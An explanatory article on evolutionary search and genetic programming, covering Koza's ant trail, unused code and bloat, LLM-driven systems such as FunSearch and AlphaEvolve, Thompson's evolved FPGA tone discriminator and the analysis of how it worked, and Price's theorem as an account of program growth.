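# Unused code and test-dependent solutions in evolutionary search, and how to read evolved programs

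## How evolutionary search makes a program

Evolutionary search solves problems by repeated variation and selection. A computer scores each candidate solution in a population on a test, makes new candidates from the ones that scored well, and repeats the process. When the candidates are programs, the method is called genetic programming. John Holland laid the groundwork in 1975, with candidates written as fixed-length strings of characters. Later researchers evolved programs of any size and shape, the settings of electronic chips and, in the 2020s, ordinary source code that a large language model (LLM) edits.

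Someone has to write the *fitness function*, the procedure that runs a candidate on the tests and returns its score, but nobody has to know in advance how to solve the problem. Many of the resulting programs contain parts that do nothing, some work only under the conditions of the test, and a person who reads one may struggle to explain how it works.

### An ant and a trail

Koza's *Evolution and Co-Evolution of Computer Programs to Control Independently-Acting Agents* used a simulated ant to introduce genetic programming in the early 1990s. The ant moves on a grid of 32 by 32 cells whose edges wrap around. Stones lie in 89 of the 1,024 cells and form a winding path, the Santa Fe trail, with gaps of one, two or three missing stones, some at corners. The ant starts in a corner of the grid facing east and can sense only the cell directly ahead.

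A program for the ant can use five instructions. ADVANCE moves the ant forward, and TURN-LEFT and TURN-RIGHT turn it. IF-SENSOR takes two sub-programs and runs the first if there is a stone ahead and the second if there isn't. PROGN runs its sub-programs one after another. The simulator repeats the program until 400 time steps have passed, and the score is the number of stones the ant has reached, from 0 to 89.

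One cycle of the search then goes like this:

1. The computer builds a population of random programs (1,000 of them, say). Nearly all are hopeless. An ant that only turns left spins on the spot, and one that only advances walks round the same row forever.
2. It runs every program on the trail and counts stones.
3. It picks parents at random, with chances proportional to score, so that an ant with 60 stones is twice as likely to become a parent as an ant with 30.
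4. It fills the next generation from those parents. In Koza's runs 10% of the new population were plain copies and 90% came from *crossover*, which joins parts of two parents.
5. It goes back to step 2.

Most systems also use *mutation*, a random change to a single candidate, such as swapping one instruction for another. Koza didn't use it for the ant, so every new program after the first generation was a recombination of existing pieces.

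Crossover on programs like these is simpler than it sounds. Each program is a tree, with instructions as nodes and sub-programs as branches, so the computer picks a random node in each parent and exchanges everything below. Koza's own illustration uses logic formulas with two inputs, D0 and D1:

```
Parent 1:  (OR (NOT D1) (AND D0 D1))
Parent 2:  (OR (OR D1 (NOT D0)) (AND (NOT D0) (NOT D1)))

Child 1:   (OR (AND (NOT D0) (NOT D1)) (AND D0 D1))
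Child 2:   (OR (OR D1 (NOT D0)) (NOT D1))
```

The swap exchanges (NOT D1) from the first parent for the final AND from the second. The children are valid formulas whichever pieces the computer swaps. The first child is true exactly when the two inputs agree. (Koza labels it exclusive-or, but as printed it is the opposite function.) The second child is always true, because either D1 or NOT D1 must hold, so one random swap has produced a formula containing a piece, (NOT D0), that has no effect on the result.

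On the ant problem, one run reached the full 89 stones in generation 7. Put into plainer notation, the winning program is:

```
if stone ahead:
    advance
else:
    turn right
    if stone ahead: advance   else: turn left
    turn left
    if stone ahead: advance   else: turn right
    advance
```

If there is a stone ahead, the ant steps onto it. Otherwise it checks the cell to its right and then the cell to its left, taking a stone if it finds one, and then steps forward regardless, which carries it across the gaps. The program has thirteen nodes when written as a tree of Koza's instructions and is about as readable as evolved programs get.

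Success is a matter of luck as well. Over 111 runs with a population of 1,000 and 51 generations, Koza found a perfect ant 43% of the time. If a single run succeeds with probability p, the number of independent runs K that gives a probability z of at least one success is

K = log(1 − z) / log(1 − p)

For z = 99% and p = 43%, that comes to about 8 runs, or 408,000 programs. Doubling the population raised the success rate to 67% and reduced the number of runs needed to 4, so the total stayed at 408,000 programs. A population of 4,000 raised the rate to 81%, but the 3 runs then needed brought the total to 612,000 programs.

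### Other forms a candidate can take

The cycle is the same for any candidates that the computer can vary and score, but their form affects what unused parts look like and how easily a person can find them.

A candidate program can be represented as a tree, a list of instructions, or a graph. The instructions in a list read and write a few registers, which are numbered storage slots, and a mutation can change an operation or the register it uses. In Cartesian genetic programming, the candidate is a graph with a fixed number of nodes. Each node has a function and a record of which earlier nodes supply its inputs, and a separate setting specifies which node supplies the output. The share of nodes that feed the output can rise or fall during the search.

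Evolutionary search can also work on plain strings of bits. Koza took the ant task from Jefferson, Collins and colleagues, whose *The Genesys System* put its ant on a similar path with gaps, called the John Muir Trail. By Koza's account, they evolved a small state machine for the ant, written as 453 bits, in a population of 65,536. After 200 generations, one machine collected all 89 stones in exactly the 200 steps allowed. Bits can also configure hardware. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic cells and connections are set by a string of configuration bits, so flipping a bit rewires the circuit, and the score can come from measurements on the physical chip.

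The newest form is source code in a general-purpose language, with an LLM making the changes. Two systems from Google DeepMind established it. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the earlier one, FunSearch. The user supplies an evaluator and a program skeleton with one function left open. At each step, FunSearch draws two earlier versions of that function from its database, pastes them into a prompt in ascending order of score, adds an empty function header with the next version number, and has the LLM write the body. This request serves as both mutation and crossover. FunSearch discards programs that crash, exceed their time or memory limits, or give invalid output, and stores the rest with their scores. The database is divided into separate sub-populations, or islands. Every four hours, FunSearch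 wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three vectors sum to zero modulo 3. It found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known, though only 4 of 140 runs found one that large.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to FunSearch. The user marks blocks of an existing codebase as open to change, and the LLM returns edits, each with a passage of current code to find and a passage to replace it. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of LLM samples. AlphaEvolve works on whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language, and needs only thousands of samples. Its headline result was a procedure for multiplying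 two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's algorithm applied recursively. AlphaEvolve found it by evolving a program that searches for such procedures, which was 15 mutations away from the starting program. A reader who wants to understand an AlphaEvolve result therefore has to distinguish the evolved program from its output.

Systems that use LLMs keep the older vocabulary of evolutionary search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports a large set of trials with AlphaEvolve, describes a population of programs, an LLM that "mutates" the better ones and an evaluator that acts as the fitness function. It also lists open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced another.

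How much the evolutionary machinery contributes in these systems is an open question. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, at $20 per method per problem. One method asked an LLM for many independent programs and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 4 of the 9 problems. The other showed the LLM a few randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 6. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so the exact counts call for some caution. But the result is a reason not to assume that everything known about selection in classic genetic programming applies to LLM-driven search. Choosing the final answer by score does carry over, since even the simplest baseline did that.

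### Parts that do nothing

*Unused code* means any part of a program whose removal would not change the program's behaviour on a stated set of inputs and conditions. Researchers usually call such parts *introns*, a term borrowed from genetics. *Semantic and Structural Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Beadle, 2009) defines introns as areas of code that do not contribute to fitness. This definition is slightly looser, because a part might change what the ant does without changing how many stones it collects.

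Here is a small ant program with a branch that never runs:

```
(IF-SENSOR
  (IF-SENSOR (ADVANCE) (TURN-LEFT))
  (TURN-RIGHT))
```

The inner IF-SENSOR runs only when there is a stone ahead. The ant hasn't moved since the outer check, so the stone is still there, the inner check always succeeds, and TURN-LEFT never gets its turn. Anything could sit in its place, including a thousand further instructions, and the ant would walk the same path. A change to that branch is a *neutral mutation*, one that leaves the score as it was. (The term also covers changes that send the ant on a different route to the same number of stones.)

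Whether code counts as unused depends on the "stated conditions" in the definition, even in a program this small. If sensing takes no time, as in much of the later work on the ant, the inner check is unused too, and the program reduces to (IF-SENSOR (ADVANCE) (TURN-RIGHT)). But in Koza's description of the task, sensing takes up a time step. The inner check then wastes a step at every stone, and an ant that needs nearly all of its 400 steps could run out before reaching the end of the trail.

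Unused code comes in two kinds, and a list of register instructions shows both:

```
r1 = x * x
r2 = x + 3
r0 = r1 + 0
output r0
```

Nothing reads r2, so the second line is *structurally unused*, meaning it has no path to the output. Tracing backwards from the output is enough to find such lines. The "+ 0" is on the path to the output but does not change it, so it is *semantically redundant*. Finding it takes some reasoning about values, or an experiment. In a tree every node is connected to the root, so nothing in an ant program is structurally unused. The dead TURN-LEFT is semantically redundant, as was the (NOT D0) in the logic formula.

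*Bloat* is growth in program size without a matching gain in score. Some growth is necessary, because Koza's first generation had trees at most four levels deep and most problems worth solving need deeper ones. Silva (2008), in *Controlling Bloat*, calls code growth a healthy result of the search for better solutions and uses the word bloat only for the excess. That excess takes computing time on every evaluation and often stalls the search. There are several competing explanations for why it builds up.

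### What selection can act on

The ant's score is a count of stones. Two programs that each reach 89 stones get the same score, even if one has thirteen nodes and the other thirteen hundred, and whether or not a person could follow either. Beadle contrasts human programmers, who usually choose a sensible way to write a procedure, with genetic programming, which often checks only whether the procedure gives the right results. Selection acts on size, clarity and behaviour outside the tests only if they affect the score or a program's chance of leaving good offspring. Several explanations of bloat depend on this effect on offspring. In Koza's ant runs, the explicit limits on size were two fixed caps on depth, four levels for the initial random programs and 15 for any program made by crossover.

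FunSearch's programs are mostly short, partly because of how it samples them. It groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, picks a group, favoring high scores, and then picks a program from that group, favoring fewer characters. Length therefore affects only the choice between programs with the same scores. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also credit the LLM, which learned from code that people wrote and tends to produce code with similar traits. The LLM's influence is separate from selection and has no counterpart in classic genetic programming.

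AlphaEvolve applies pressure toward simple programs only if the user asks for it. Novikov and colleagues suggest that a separate LLM could grade simplicity, among other qualities, and that the grade could be added to the other scores or used to discard candidates. Measuring program size doesn't necessarily mean selecting for small programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), an application to encrypted computing, mentions program length and code complexity as measures for keeping the database diverse, which is a reason to keep some long programs.

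The same logic applies to requirements that the user forgot to write down. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions.

A *condition-dependent solution* works under the conditions in which the search scored it but fails or does worse when those conditions change. Koza's thirteen-node ant is a mild example. It checks only the cells directly ahead, to the right and to the left before it steps forward, which is enough to reach all 89 stones on the Santa Fe trail. The search never scored the ant on a trail where the next stone lay two cells to the side with nothing nearer. On such a trail, the ant would walk straight past the stone.

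## One evolved circuit, from search to explanation

Koza scored his ants in a simulator, where nothing outside the simulated grid could influence the result. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran a search that loaded each candidate circuit onto a real FPGA and scored the voltage at its output pin. Any physical effect in the silicon, even one that no circuit diagram shows, could therefore add to the score.

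The evolved circuit distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022), which repeats the experiment on newer hardware, describes the original as the most famous in its field. People have retold it so often that several details have changed, mostly in ways that make the circuit seem more fragile than it was.

### The task and the chip

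Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes a search that could use only a 10 × 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, a chip with 64 × 64 cells. Each cell contains a function unit that takes its inputs from the four neighbouring cells and can compute any logical function of two inputs. Each of the cell's four outputs carries either the result of that function or a signal arriving from one of the other sides, so a cell can compute a function while also relaying signals between its neighbours.

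A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, configured the circuit. Thompson fixed the positions of the input and output beforehand. No setting of the bits can damage this chip, so the search could try any combination.

The input was a square wave, which alternates between a high and a low voltage, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. Ideally, the output would stay at +5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. Thompson imagined such a circuit decoding data sent over a telephone line as two frequencies, though he meant the task as a first step, not a product.

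Telling the two tones apart would be easy with a clock. A human designer would count clock ticks between the peaks of the wave and find ten times as many for the low tone (Davidson 1997, *Creatures from primordial silicon*). Thompson provided no clock, and no external resistors or capacitors that could serve as a timer. The cells respond in a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the 10 kHz wave lasts 100,000 nanoseconds and one cycle of the 1 kHz wave lasts a million. The simplest clock to build from cells is a ring oscillator, a loop of cells with a signal running round it, but Thompson estimated that one slow enough to help would need far more than 100 cells. Many people told him the task was impossible.

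### What the search rewarded

The population held 50 strings of 1,800 bits, all random at the start. To make each new generation, the computer copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49. It chose parents by rank, and the top string was expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle one. With a probability of 0.7, crossover cut two parents at the same point and joined the front of one to the back of the other. Mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

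Scoring one candidate took about five seconds. The computer reset the chip, loaded the bits and played ten half-second bursts of tone, five of each frequency, with no gaps and in an order that it reshuffled every time. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. Up to a constant factor, the score was

score = | k₁ × (sum of the readings for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of the readings for the 10 kHz bursts) |

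In words, it is the gap between the average output voltage during one tone and the average during the other, in either direction.

Thompson's earlier versions of this function checked only whether the output was above or below the chip's threshold for a logical 1. Searches using them failed because a circuit slightly better than its parent scored no higher. The constants k₁ and k₂ fixed a different problem. A circuit that wires its input straight to its output spends half its time high whichever tone is playing, so it should score zero. But small quirks in how the integrator measured square waves gave such circuits a slightly positive score, and the search got stuck on them permanently. Thompson measured the quirk and set k₁ to 1/30730.746 and k₂ to 1/30527.973 so that copying the input scored zero. The two constants differ by less than 1%, so an error that small had been enough to stall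 the search.

The search tested 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations, or 250,000 tests in all. At five seconds each, the tests would take about fourteen and a half days, and the full run took two to three weeks. It covered only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁵⁴² configurations that 1,800 bits allow.

An oscilloscope on the output pin showed how the best circuit changed:

| Generation | Output during 1 kHz | Output during 10 kHz |
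|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady +5 V | Steady +5 V |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady +5 V | Still not steady |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady 0 V, apart from rare spikes | Steady +5 V, apart from rare spikes |
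| 4,100 | Steady 0 V | Steady +5 V |

The scoring explains an apparent step backwards between generations 1,100 and 1,400, when the search replaced a clean response to the low tone with messy responses to both tones. The score depended on the gap between the average outputs for the two tones. A steady 5 volts for one tone and a copied square wave for the other, which averages about 2.5 volts, gives a gap of 2.5 volts. For illustration, an output that is high 80% of the time for one tone and 20% of the time for the other gives a gap of 3 volts, however messy it looks. The two tones later swapped roles, which didn't lower the score because the direction of the gap didn't matter.

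Thompson remarks that the waveforms around generation 2,550 would look absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is physically a small group of transistors with very high amplification, and it behaves like logic if the designer follows certain rules. The most important rule is that a signal may loop back to its source only at moments set by a clock or some other coordination. The score did not require circuits to follow these rules, so the search was in effect wiring together amplifiers.

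The run continued for about 900 generations after the last spikes disappeared, with no visible change in the best circuit. Thompson took the best individual of generation 5,000 as the final circuit and used the rest of his paper to try to explain it.

### Which cells mattered

The diagram of the final circuit was a tangle of feedback loops. Thompson began by tracing every path that led to the output and deleting everything else from the drawing. When a cell's function should have ignored one of its inputs, he still kept that input as a possible path, because nobody knew how these units really behave inside loops that run without a clock. About half of the cells and wires remained.

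Some of these could still be semantically redundant, so he went on to test the cells themselves. *Clamping* a cell means fixing the output of its function at a constant 0 or 1. It is a form of *knock-out test*, in which an experimenter disables one part and measures whether the behaviour changes. Thompson wrote a program that did the following:

1. Pick a cell at random and clamp it to a random value.
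2. Score the circuit again.
3. If the score has dropped, release the cell. Otherwise leave the clamp in place.
4. Repeat, building up the largest possible set of clamped cells.

The tests had to be longer than those in the original search because noise in each measurement could mask a small loss in performance. Even the longer tests could not detect the effect of clamping any one of several cells in the top-left corner, but by the time the program had clamped them all, the circuit was noticeably worse. Thompson tested those cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each clamp in case a rare spike appeared.

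That left 32 cells. The functions of the other 68 were unused code in the sense of the previous section, for two input tones and one chip in one laboratory. Some of those 68 cells were still needed, because a clamped cell could carry a neighbour's signal across. Thompson suspected that the number of cells in use was small because searches like his tend to drift towards circuits that most mutations leave unharmed, and a circuit can become more robust to mutation by depending on fewer cells.

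Some of the 32 cells, which Thompson shaded grey in his diagram, had no connected path to the output. They had been removed from the drawing at the tracing stage, but the circuit performed worse when he clamped them. Tracing is enough to identify unused instructions in a program, but it could not rule out these cells' influence because the diagram showed only the connections that the manufacturer had designed. Neighbouring cells also share the same silicon and power supply, and Thompson proposed that a grey cell might affect its neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

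Retellings get the grey cells wrong more often than any other part of the story. Davidson wrote that there were five of them in addition to 32 essential cells, and that the circuit stopped working if Thompson disconnected them. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, a popular web article that sowbug (2012) reposted in part under the same title, says that 37 cells were in use, five of them disconnected, and that the chip could no longer tell the tones apart when Thompson disabled any one of the five.

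Thompson's own account is less dramatic. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner had a small effect. Either unwanted pulses appeared in the output, or the output took slightly longer to switch when the tone changed. But clamping the function of one grey cell at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely, although no neighbour used that function's result. Two active signals were also routed through this cell, which may help explain the effect. Thompson credits the whole performance to 32 cells, a total that seems to include the grey ones. He does not state how many cells are grey in the text, but shades them in the diagram. The figure of 37 seems to count the grey cells twice.

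Thompson clamped cells one at a time and measured after each, which let him tell the one important grey cell from the minor ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by researchers in the field, incorrectly describes him as disabling everything outside the main circuit, assuming it would make no difference.

### Temperature, position and a second chip

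The search had scored the circuit on only two frequencies, at the laboratory's ambient temperatures, on one corner of one chip. Thompson changed each of these conditions in turn.

Varying the input frequency gave the most reassuring result. At the normal temperature, the output was a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. At frequencies in between, it flickered, spending less time at 5 volts as the frequency fell. Both test tones were well outside this range, and the circuit also responded sensibly to frequencies not used during its evolution.

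During the search, the chip's case had been at about 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees. Thompson heated it to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Heat moved the flickering region to higher frequencies, and cold moved it to lower ones. At 43 °C the region had just reached the high tone, and the output dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C the region had just reached the low tone, and the output jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. The circuit worked perfectly over the whole 10-degree range it had been exposed to during the search.

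The circuit's behaviour drifted as the temperature changed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes it as working "only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab", which is misleading if it suggests that any small change in temperature made the circuit fail. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended entirely on the behaviour of its components, and properties such as resistance and capacitance change with temperature. A conventional digital circuit works unchanged as it warms up, then fails abruptly near its limit, but its temperature range is much wider. Davidson gives −20 to 80 °C as typical for a microprocessor of the time, and by that standard a 10-degree range is a serious defect in a product.

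To test the effect of position, Thompson loaded the final population onto a completely different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The individual that had been best in the old corner lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score without further evolution. When he continued the search in the new region, it reached perfect performance again after 100 generations, compared with 4,100 from scratch. He then moved the new population back to the original corner, where its best individual got worse and another member behaved perfectly.

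The members of the population were close relatives by this stage. They had become so before the scores began to climb, which surprised people who expected a search to need variety at that point. Their small differences were still enough that at least one of the other 49 circuits already worked on the second patch of silicon. Someone who had saved only the champion would have concluded that the design didn't transfer.

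In the 1997 paper, Thompson didn't test the circuit on a second chip, but he expected trouble there because no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances. He later reported that the circuit performed worse on another chip of the same type. Damn Interesting's statement that it did not work reliably on other chips is therefore fair, but versions in which it simply stops working overstate the failure. The circuit is a condition-dependent solution of the kind that degrades when conditions change. As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and he went on to pursue this approach.

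### Working out how it worked

In 1997 Thompson told Davidson, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works." His best guess was that the feedback loops made delayed copies of the input, which interfered with the original signal.

Davidson's article also discusses whether this ignorance matters. Inman Harvey, who headed Thompson's research centre, asked how acceptable an evolved part would be in a safety-critical system if nobody understood it. He and Pierre Marchal, an engineer at a Swiss research centre, agreed that the answer was to test such chips exhaustively. In their view, a chip's inner workings don't matter if it behaves properly under every likely combination of inputs and conditions. Marchal pointed out that nobody tests every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either.

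Two years later Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis of the circuit that gave a reason not to rely on tests alone. The tests in an evolutionary search are short because they take up nearly all of the running time. Yet even simple systems with feedback can run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour with no outside cause. A five-second test cannot detect such a change, and a much longer one might miss it too. Someone who understands the mechanism well enough may be able to rule it out.

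They also warned that an evolved circuit may not divide into parts with separate jobs, as human designs nearly always do, so the question "what is this part for?" may have no answer. What they offered was a set of tactics:

- Observe the circuit under abnormal conditions. Change the input signal, the temperature or the supply voltage, replace a part, or inject a signal at an internal point. Measuring an internal voltage is useful too, but the act of measuring puts an extra load on that point and can stop the circuit from working.
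- Apply standard electronic theory wherever a part of the circuit is simple enough.
- Simulate the circuit. If the simulation fails to behave like the original, the behaviour must depend on something that the simulator leaves out.
- Build the circuit again from separate small chips, which are easier to probe. A failure here is informative for the same reason.
- Record power consumption. In chips of this type (CMOS) it follows the rate at which internal voltages change, so it shows when the circuit is active.
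- Pick up electromagnetic emissions from the chip with a tuned radio receiver.
- Go back to the ancestors. The mechanism may be plainer when it first appears than after thousands of generations of polishing.
- Compare the variants in the final population that score well, since what they share is probably the mechanism.

For the tone discriminator, they started with an abnormal input, raising the frequency slowly from 1 to 10 kHz. At the frequencies in between, the output flickered but was always either fully high or fully low, which suggested that some of the circuit might be ordinary logic. They drew the diagram as if every cell were a proper logic gate and found that it divided into three parts, which they called A, B and C.

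Parts A and B contain many feedback loops, but also many gates such as AND and OR, where one input can determine the output by itself. For example, if one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is. When the input tone is high, a cascade of these gates breaks every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, everything in both parts settles to a fixed value and stays there until the input goes low. Part C is a loop that feeds its output back to itself after about 9 nanoseconds. During this time it holds its current state, and the circuit's output comes from part C.

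Next they found that the output changes only when the input falls from high to low. After one short high pulse the output goes high, more short pulses leave it high, and one long pulse brings it back down. The output settles within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The time between pulses doesn't matter as long as it is at least 200 nanoseconds.

So the circuit measures how long the input stays high, rather than its frequency. That time is 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one. Every test wave in the search spent equal time high and low, so measuring either quantity would have earned the same score. The circuit should therefore identify 50-microsecond pulses arriving at 1 kHz as the high tone, even though 1 kHz is the low tone's frequency. Clamping experiments would not have revealed this, nor would any number of extra tests with ordinary square waves.

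The finding also made the circuit harder to explain. Its output depends on how long the pulse lasted, but nothing happens in the circuit for nearly all of the pulse. With no oscillation to count and no signal travelling round a loop, the circuit seemed to have no way to record the elapsed time.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and tried to disprove it in several ways. They recorded the power consumption, which fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an external pin, one at a time. Some of these probes altered or destroyed the behaviour, but others let them observe at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked, and they saw no activity. In case pulses too short to see from outside were circulating, they built a detector for them out of two spare cells on the chip, but it detected none.

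In a software simulation, the circuit also settled within a few tens of nanoseconds, but it never distinguished the tones with any of the delays and stray capacitances tried. A copy made from separate chips, with matching relative delays, failed as well. These failures indicate that the length of the pulse was recorded by a physical feature of this FPGA that appears in neither the logic diagram nor the models.

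Thompson and Layzell found the best clue in the circuit's ancestors. They went back through the run to the first circuit that responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell's function ignored, which should have made no difference. The loops hadn't changed either, which was further evidence against circulating pulses as the explanation.

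The same two-speed oscillation turned up inside part A of the final circuit. From there the explanation runs as follows:

1. While the input is high, A, B and C are static, but some property of the chip changes slowly with the length of the pulse.
2. When the input falls, A starts to oscillate. How it starts depends on that property.
3. Parts B and C convert the difference in A's first 100 nanoseconds or so into a decision, high or low.
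4. C holds the decision steady at the output while the rest of the circuit goes on oscillating.

Thompson and Layzell understood the third and fourth steps well enough to reproduce them in simulation. These steps depend on precise delays in the signals from A to B and C. This explained the role of the grey cells, which fine-tune those delays without computing anything the circuit needs. Every grey cell is on or next to the path of those signals, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip.

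The researchers could not explain the first step. They had ruled out activity in the circuit, slow warming of the components, and metastability (a gate hovering between 0 and 1 before it settles). They guessed that a stray capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

Even so, they could answer the question that had motivated the work, and concluded that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely. Every high half-cycle of the tone forces the logic into the same fixed state, so the circuit starts afresh each cycle and has little opportunity to build up some rare condition over hours or days. This is a good argument about the logic, but by their own account the reset doesn't erase whatever stores the length of the pulse. Some of the confidence therefore depends on a component that nobody has identified.

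### The same task on a modern chip

For two decades hardly anyone could check any of this. Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after Thompson's experiments. The series was unusual because Xilinx had published what every configuration bit does, as Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) explain in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*. Later manufacturers kept that information secret and often encrypted the configuration file, or bitstream, for reasons of cost and security. Without knowing what each bit does, outside researchers could hardly use evolutionary search to rewire a chip bit by bit.

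The Lattice iCE40, a cheap, low-power FPGA, made such experiments possible again, because outsiders had reverse-engineered its bitstream format by 2015. Each of its logic blocks has eight logic elements, where an XC6216 cell has one, and the wiring between blocks is much more complicated. On the model Whitley and colleagues used for their own oscillator experiments, the largest unbroken area of blocks is 6 × 16 rather than 10 × 10. Each block takes 864 configuration bits, so they had to switch off most of the options to keep the search manageable.

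Speed was also an obstacle. Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds to load each candidate, so loading alone would take ten days in a search the size of Thompson's, which had 250,000 candidates. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), in *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*, calculated that leaving redundant data out of the bitstream would save more than 11 hours over 250,000 reconfigurations.

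*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* returned to the tone discriminator task. The project mapped the structure of the old Xilinx chip onto an iCE40, reconfigured it at over 130 times the rate of earlier approaches, and evolved a working circuit. Thompson's result was therefore not specific to one discontinued chip.

The abstract lists the evolved circuit, the experimental set-up and the gain in speed, but no analysis of how the new circuit tells the tones apart. Such an analysis would be useful, but it might not settle what Thompson and Layzell left open. They traced the timing to some property of the XC6216, and a search on different silicon could have found a different solution.

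## Why unused code accumulates

Every candidate in Thompson's search had exactly 100 cells, no matter how few it used. A program written as a tree has no fixed limit on its size. In many runs of genetic programming, the average program size stays flat for a while, then grows quickly once bloat begins, and much of the added code does nothing.

This is odd, because the score doesn't reward length, and crossover, averaged over both children, removes exactly as much code as it inserts. Silva reviews six main theories of the cause and notes that they don't necessarily contradict each other, since some refine or generalise others. All six require the search to select for fitness.

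### Growth needs selection

Tackett (1994), in *Recombination, selection, and the genetic construction of computer programs*, scored programs by the patterns they contained, without running them. The target was (BAZ (BAR Z X) (FOO X Y)), whose names mean nothing. An exact match scored 1.0. A program scored 0.25 if it had either (BAR Z X) or (FOO X Y) in its proper place under BAZ, and 0.125 if it had either one anywhere else. The first population also contained random numbers and functions such as NOP_2, which scored nothing by themselves.

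Tackett compared six ways of breeding programs on this task. Parents were chosen either by one of two kinds of tournament, in which the fittest of six randomly drawn programs wins, or at random, regardless of fitness. Each of these three methods was paired with ordinary crossover and with *brood recombination*, in which two parents produce ten children and only the best two survive. Tackett ran each combination twenty times, using the same twenty random seeds.

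For the first two or three generations, average size grew in proportion to selection pressure, which is how strongly the search favours fitter programs. Growth then tapered off. Tackett attributes this to the cap on depth and to the target itself, since a program with anything extra in it could not score 1.0. According to Silva, Tackett found no growth only when the search disregarded fitness entirely, and later experiments by others confirmed this, even with mutation as the only operator. (Random parents with brood recombination don't meet that condition, because picking the best two of ten children is itself selection. That combination sometimes found the target, while random parents with ordinary crossover never did.)

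A theorem George Price published in 1970 for population genetics explains why selection matters so much. It splits the change in the average of any trait, in this case program length, into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and children.

Suppose there are N programs. Program i has length Lᵢ and fitness fᵢ, and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, as in Koza's ant runs. That chance is fᵢ divided by the total fitness, which is N times the mean fitness. The expected length of a parent is therefore

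Σ Lᵢ fᵢ / (N × mean fitness) = mean of (L × f) / mean fitness

Subtracting the current mean length gives

[mean of (L × f) − mean length × mean fitness] / mean fitness

The expression in brackets is the covariance of length and fitness, which is positive when longer programs tend to be fitter. If crossover and mutation leave the average length alone, the children are on average as long as their parents, and so

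expected change in mean length = Cov(length, fitness) / mean fitness

The result rests on three assumptions:

- The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to fitness. If the search chooses parents by rank or tournament, each program's expected number of offspring takes the place of its fitness.
- Variation doesn't change length on average. Ordinary subtree crossover satisfies this because whatever it cuts from one parent it puts into the other. An operator that tends to add code would contribute growth of its own.
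- No cap on size or depth rejects any children.

Here is a population of four:

| Length | Fitness | Length × fitness | Chance of being chosen as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2/16 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 3/16 |
| 15 | 5 | 75 | 5/16 |
| 20 | 6 | 120 | 6/16 |

The mean length is 12.5 and the mean fitness is 4. The products of length and fitness average 58.75, and subtracting 12.5 × 4 = 50 leaves a covariance of 8.75. Dividing by the mean fitness gives an expected growth of 2.19, so the next generation should average about 14.7 nodes. If the search chose parents at random, every program would have the same expected number of offspring, so the covariance and the expected growth would both be zero.

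The equation gives the condition for growth but doesn't explain why length and fitness should covary. Early in a run, they may covary because longer programs can do more. Late in a run, when the best programs all have the same score, the covariance has to come from the programs that score worse. Crossover breaks many children in every generation, and if the broken ones are shorter on average than the intact ones, average program length grows. Theories of bloat differ mainly in how they explain why shorter programs should do worse.

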